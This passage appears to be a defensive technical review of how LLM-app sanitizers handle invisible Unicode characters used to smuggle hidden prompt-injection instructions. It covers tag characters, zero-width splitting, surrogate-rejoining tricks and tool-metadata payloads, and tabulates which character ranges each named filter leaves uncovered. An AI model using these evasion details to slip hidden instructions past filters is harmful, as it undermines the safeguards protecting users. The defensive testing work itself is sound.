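| Input | Correct result | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "cafe", U+200D, U+0301 | "café" in four code points | normalizing before stripping |
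| "pay", `&#8203;`, "ment" in a web page | the model receives "payment" | decoding HTML after the filter |
| Forbidden phrase with zero width spaces in it | rejection | searching before stripping |
| Letter, U+034F, stray variation selector, full stop | rejection, or the letter and full stop alone | checking context only once |
| Tag character inside a code block | the same policy as for other code | skipping code blocks |

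The developer should run these cases through the whole application and record the string it sends to the model. The second case would pass a test of the filter function alone even if a later component decoded the HTML.

Louck and colleagues recommend scanning the text, decoding one level of nested encoding, and repeating until nothing changes. That works for a copy that the application only scans, but the extra rounds of decoding could corrupt the text it delivers.

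Running the filter a second time should change nothing:

sanitize(sanitize(x)) = sanitize(x)

The developer can check this on all the earlier cases and on random strings that mix letters, accents, DI characters and unpaired surrogates. AWS's guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows why the strings should include surrogates. Java stores a character above U+FFFF as two 16-bit units, a high surrogate followed by a low one. An attacker can place one complete tag character between the two halves of another. A filter that deletes the complete character then joins the outer halves into a new tag character.

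The corrected Java code in the guide deletes tag characters and unpaired surrogates, repeating until the string stops changing. One pass is enough, because deleting the unpaired surrogates leaves no halves that could join. The loop is harmless, though, and would protect a version of the filter that kept unpaired surrogates.

The same code would fail the test on legitimate text. Before checking whether a code point is a surrogate, it converts the number to a 16-bit `char`, which keeps only the last four hexadecimal digits. It therefore treats U+2D800 as the surrogate U+D800. The code deletes all 2,048 rare Chinese characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF and some visible symbols at U+1D800 and above, so a test that uses only English text would not catch the bug.

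### How common approaches score

These scores follow from the property's ranges, with no particular implementation involved:

| Filter removes | Total (405) | Tag characters (97) | Variation selectors (260) | Others (48) | Reserved (3,769) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, applies NFKC only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U+200B to U+200D and U+FEFF | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| U+E0000 to U+E007F | 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
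| category Cf | 138 | 97 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| categories Cf and Mn | 401 | 97 | 260 | 44 | 0 |
| the full DI property | 405 | 97 | 260 | 48 | 3,769 |

Removing all Cf characters is probably the best of the simple approaches. It takes one line of code in most languages and removes tag characters and zero-width characters, the two types Graves used to get models to follow hidden instructions. But it leaves all the variation selectors and deletes the 32 visible format characters.

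A developer with a Cf filter can cover the default-ignorable characters it misses by adding 267 characters in nine ranges: U+034F, U+115F–U+1160, U+17B4–U+17B5, U+180B–U+180D, U+180F, U+3164, U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+FFA0 and U+E0100–U+E01EF. The filter should also stop deleting visible Cf characters. Using the DI property is simpler than making both changes, gives the same result and also covers the reserved code points.

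The full property scores 405, but a filter that deletes everything it matches fails most of the samples with invisible characters. Such a filter is acceptable for a tool name, but general text also needs the context rules.

### Normalizers and short lists

Several of the published examples come from software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to external tools. In version 1.0.0 of ExMCP, an MCP library, the function `normalize_unicode` applies NFC and so removes none of the 405 characters. Its documentation warns that the function "is not a complete security control by itself".

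PromptShield, a set of tools for scanning prompts, includes a detector that compares text with its NFKC form. According to PromptShield's *Unicode Normalization Detector*, the detector reports only the characters that NFKC changes. This is useful for wide letters and mathematical alphabets, but of the 405 it can report only the two Hangul fillers with compatibility mappings. PromptShield also lists zero-width characters and bidi attacks as targets of its scanning engine, so this detector alone doesn't show what the whole product can catch.

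PromptShield also has a separate package that changes text. According to *@promptshield/sanitizer*, a page by the software security company Socket, the package removes at least 20 characters: U+200B to U+200D and similar characters, U+FEFF, and the variation selectors U+FE00 to U+FE0F. The page doesn't list the tag characters or the other 240 numbered variation selectors. The package applies NFKC only in strict mode, which is a good choice because the default then leaves 2⁵ intact. But deleting U+FE0F everywhere affects ordinary emoji, such as the red heart.

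The shared clean-up function in Zeph's *sanitize.rs* (2026), from version 0.16.1 of the open-source package zeph-common, removes control codes and nine bidi controls (U+202A–U+202E and U+2066–U+2069). It targets text that looks different from what it contains, and does not remove zero-width characters. Another package in the project, zeph-mcp 0.18.6 (Zeph, 2026), strips all format characters from tool definitions when a tool is registered, before the definitions enter the system prompt, and has no setting to turn this off.

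*enclawed* is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects language models to chat services. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes its prompt filter as five steps in the version of 1 May:

1. Replace control codes other than the tab with U+FFFD.
2. Remove U+202A–U+202E and U+2066–U+2069.
3. Remove U+200B–U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF.
4. Put a visible marker before any line that begins like a chat role, such as "system:".
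5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that untrusted text can't close a code block around it.

The second and third steps cover 14 of the 405 characters. Tag characters and variation selectors pass through.

The fifth step adds an invisible character to text that the filter has just cleaned. Running the filter again gives the same output, so the repetition test misses the problem, but the check for remaining DI characters catches it. If a later component strips zero-width characters, it will remove this protection and restore the line of backticks. A visible character, like the marker in step 4, would be safer.

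The order of the steps may also cause trouble. Read literally, the first step also replaces line feeds, because they are control codes. The fourth and fifth steps look for particular lines, but by then the text would usually be a single line. Metere reports that all 356 of the project's tests pass, including 95 simulated attacks, but this is weak evidence of coverage unless the tests include the missing characters. Metere does not promise a complete defence against prompt injection, and calls that an open research problem.

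llm_security's *sanitization.rs*, from version 0.1.0 of a Rust package, prepares program code for review by a model. It removes U+200B–U+200D and U+FEFF, plus a separate list of right-to-left override characters. Even if that list held all 12 bidi controls, the total would be 16. It sensibly removes invisible characters before its other steps, but those steps would fail the test on legitimate text. The function turns every run of white space, including line breaks, into one space, so a `//` comment swallows the rest of the program. It also replaces 12 Cyrillic and Greek letters with Latin ones and leaves the rest, which produces Russian words in a mixture of two alphabets.

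The package also has a method for checking whether cleaning was effective. It returns true if the function removed something or if the original contained none of 15 suspicious phrases. A harmless-looking sentence followed by a message in tag characters can meet the second condition, so the method returns true even though the message is still there. A test should always inspect the output itself.

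Louck and colleagues' scanner has the shortest list. Their summary of its coverage gives zero-width characters as U+200B–U+200D, three of the 405. Their main defence, however, checks that the signed shopping cart matches the products and prices the agent displayed, which doesn't depend on reading text.

### Filters by category, and one for tag characters

LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, chooses which characters to remove by general category. Its documentation page, *Invisible Text Scanner*, says the scanner removes format characters, control codes, private-use characters and unassigned code points. These categories include 138 of the 405 assigned default-ignorable code points and all 3,769 reserved ones. The page describes the threat as private-use text, but its sample code produces tag characters, which the scanner also removes because they are format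 characters.

Removing all unassigned code points also deletes visible characters that are newer than the program's Unicode tables. Control codes include the tab and the line feed, and the page lists no exception for them, so anyone adopting the scanner should check that it keeps line breaks.

The security company Zscaler has an MCP server that cleans the text its tools return, such as rule descriptions typed by an administrator. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* lists many zero-width characters and all the bidi controls, plus every format, private-use and unassigned code point. The server therefore covers the same code points as LLM Guard, but it explicitly keeps tabs and line breaks. Cleaning is on by default and applies to every registered tool. The page has no date; Zscaler's *Release Notes* (2026) list version 0.15.1 for 12 August.

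Zscaler's server strips invisible characters before it cleans HTML. This order is safe only if no later step, including the HTML cleaning, turns `&#8203;` into a real zero width space. The server also leaves the keys of structured data unchanged, because altering them could break programs that look values up by key. Rejecting keys that contain invisible characters would avoid the need to alter them. The 46 tests include a right-to-left override and zero width spaces, which the filter lists explicitly. A test generated from the data file would also have covered the variation selectors.

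LangChain's *sanitize control chars* describes a function that deletes a list of invisible and bidi characters, then replaces any remaining control or format character with a space. The two steps cover at least the 138 format characters. The function is meant partly for terminal error messages, where an extra space does little harm, but in a prompt the space can split a word.

A filter limited to these categories would let through FireTail's emoji smuggling, which usually relies on variation selectors.

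AWS's guide covers only the tag block, which accounts for 97 of the 405 characters. It begins with a function that AWS says people often recommend online. That function fails on nested surrogates, and it also keeps U+E007F CANCEL TAG because it uses "greater than or equal to" at the upper boundary. Testing one case per character would catch the boundary error. The guide's own versions fix it, though AWS acknowledges that they turn some flag emoji into plain black flags.

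Developers should also test the guide's other samples before using them. The Python version has a comment starting with `//`, which is a division operator in Python, so the code doesn't run as printed. AWS also suggests settings for Bedrock Guardrails, its service for screening prompts, with five surrogate pairs as examples of tag characters, but the pairs decode to variation selectors between U+E0120 and U+E017F.

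| Sanitizer or scanner | Version or date | Covered, of 405 | Largest ranges not covered or not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExMCP | 1.0.0 | 0 | all |
| Louck and colleagues, text scanner | 2026 | 3 | tag characters, variation selectors |
| llm_security | 0.1.0 | 4, plus overrides | tag characters, variation selectors |
| Zeph, shared function | 0.16.1 | 9 | tag characters, variation selectors |
| Metere, enclawed | 1 May 2026 | 14 | tag characters, variation selectors |
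| Socket on PromptShield's sanitizer | not given | at least 20 | tag characters, U+E0100–U+E01EF |
| AWS, sample code | not given | 97 | variation selectors |
| Zeph, tool definitions | 0.18.6 | 138 | variation selectors |
| Protect AI, LLM Guard | not given | 138 | variation selectors |
| Zscaler, MCP server | not given | 138 | variation selectors |
| LangChain | not given | at least 138 | variation selectors |

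These counts come from the published code and descriptions, and a later release may cover more. A team that uses one of these products can run the 405 cases against its own installation.

### What NFKC contributed in three experiments

Three studies from 2026 tested defences that combined NFKC with another component, so readers could easily credit normalization with the other component's effect.

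The sanitizer in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) removes no characters. It applies NFKC, converts the text to lowercase and raises an alarm if it finds both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "password". The assumed attacker is a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool metadata. A user sees this metadata once, when approving the server, and the agent's software then passes it to the model.

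Rashidi tried eight techniques, and four evaded the sanitizer. Only one of the four used invisible text, an instruction written in tag characters. NFKC leaves these characters unchanged, so the search found no Latin letters to match. The other three were visible: a request for credentials phrased as a parameter description, a dangerous default setting, and a tool with the same name as a trusted one. Removing all DI characters would therefore have reduced the evasions from four to three.

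The tag technique was also the only one the study counted as invisible to a human reviewer. Rashidi worked this out by stripping invisible characters from the text, not by photographing the approval windows of real products. Rashidi attributes the result to fonts having no shapes for tag characters. This explanation is incomplete, because a missing shape would normally appear as a box if the character lacked the DI property.

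The results were the same on three server libraries, which suggests that the weakness doesn't come from one programmer's mistake. The study didn't include a language model, so it shows what would reach a model but not what the model would do. The sanitizer raised no false alarms on 25 harmless tool descriptions, but with so few samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 11%.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, did use a step that removes characters. Their benchmark tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents related to a question and gives them to a model along with it. The collection has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions hidden in five ways. Zero-width characters account for 1,330 of the pages. These are the shares of queries in which the model followed a hidden instruction:

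| Hidden in | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode step | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Hidden HTML text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Average of all five | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The Unicode step cut the success of zero-width attacks by two thirds and added only about 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second. But Guo and Wei describe this step in two ways. In their account of the pipeline, it applies NFKC "plus control stripping". In their list of configurations, they call it Unicode normalization, with NFKC as the example, and say that this removes zero-width characters.

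NFKC removes no zero-width characters, so the stripping step must account for the reduction in zero-width attacks and must cover more than control codes. Guo and Wei don't list the characters that step removes, and they report no run with NFKC alone. A developer who read the results table and added only NFKC would expect the same reduction and would probably get none.

Of the attacks that got past the defences, 31% involved zero-width or look-alike characters in code or preformatted text. Guo and Wei say that normalization can miss look-alikes in these blocks. This is a good reason to include code blocks in the order tests, since an attacker can put any text in one.

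The third study, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), makes NFKC's role easier to see because its cleaning has separate steps. It tested nine programs that try to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, using altered samples of both, and then repeated the test after cleaning the samples. The cleaning removed zero-width characters, replaced 47 look-alike letters with Latin ones, and finally applied NFKC.

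Zero-width characters made some detectors much less accurate. One that should have flagged about 1% of human documents flagged 98% of them. After cleaning, its rate returned to 1%, and all nine detectors performed as they had on the original text. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. Shill and Nandi attribute the other 3% to NFKC changing characters already present in the originals. Stripping therefore repaired the zero-width attacks without help from NFKC, which only damaged some of the original text.

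NFKC may not account for all of that 3%. Shill and Nandi also report that their table of look-alikes alters 60 of the 2,160 unattacked documents, or 2.8%. Unless that count includes NFKC's changes, the table could explain most of the documents that didn't match. Comparing the text after each step would show which step changed it, and a sanitizer's test can easily include this comparison.

Their results for look-alike letters also show why a test should compare strings exactly. After cleaning, the attacked documents were 98.8% similar to the originals by one measure, but only 31% matched exactly, mainly because the attack replaced some capital I's with a Cyrillic letter and the cleaning table covered only the Greek look-alike. A larger table of 1,861 entries from the Unicode Consortium left fewer look-alikes but altered 15.3% of the unattacked documents.

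Both of the study's collections are in English, where stripping every zero-width character does almost no harm. In a Persian collection, the same step would remove every non-joiner, and each document that had used one correctly would lower the share of documents restored exactly.
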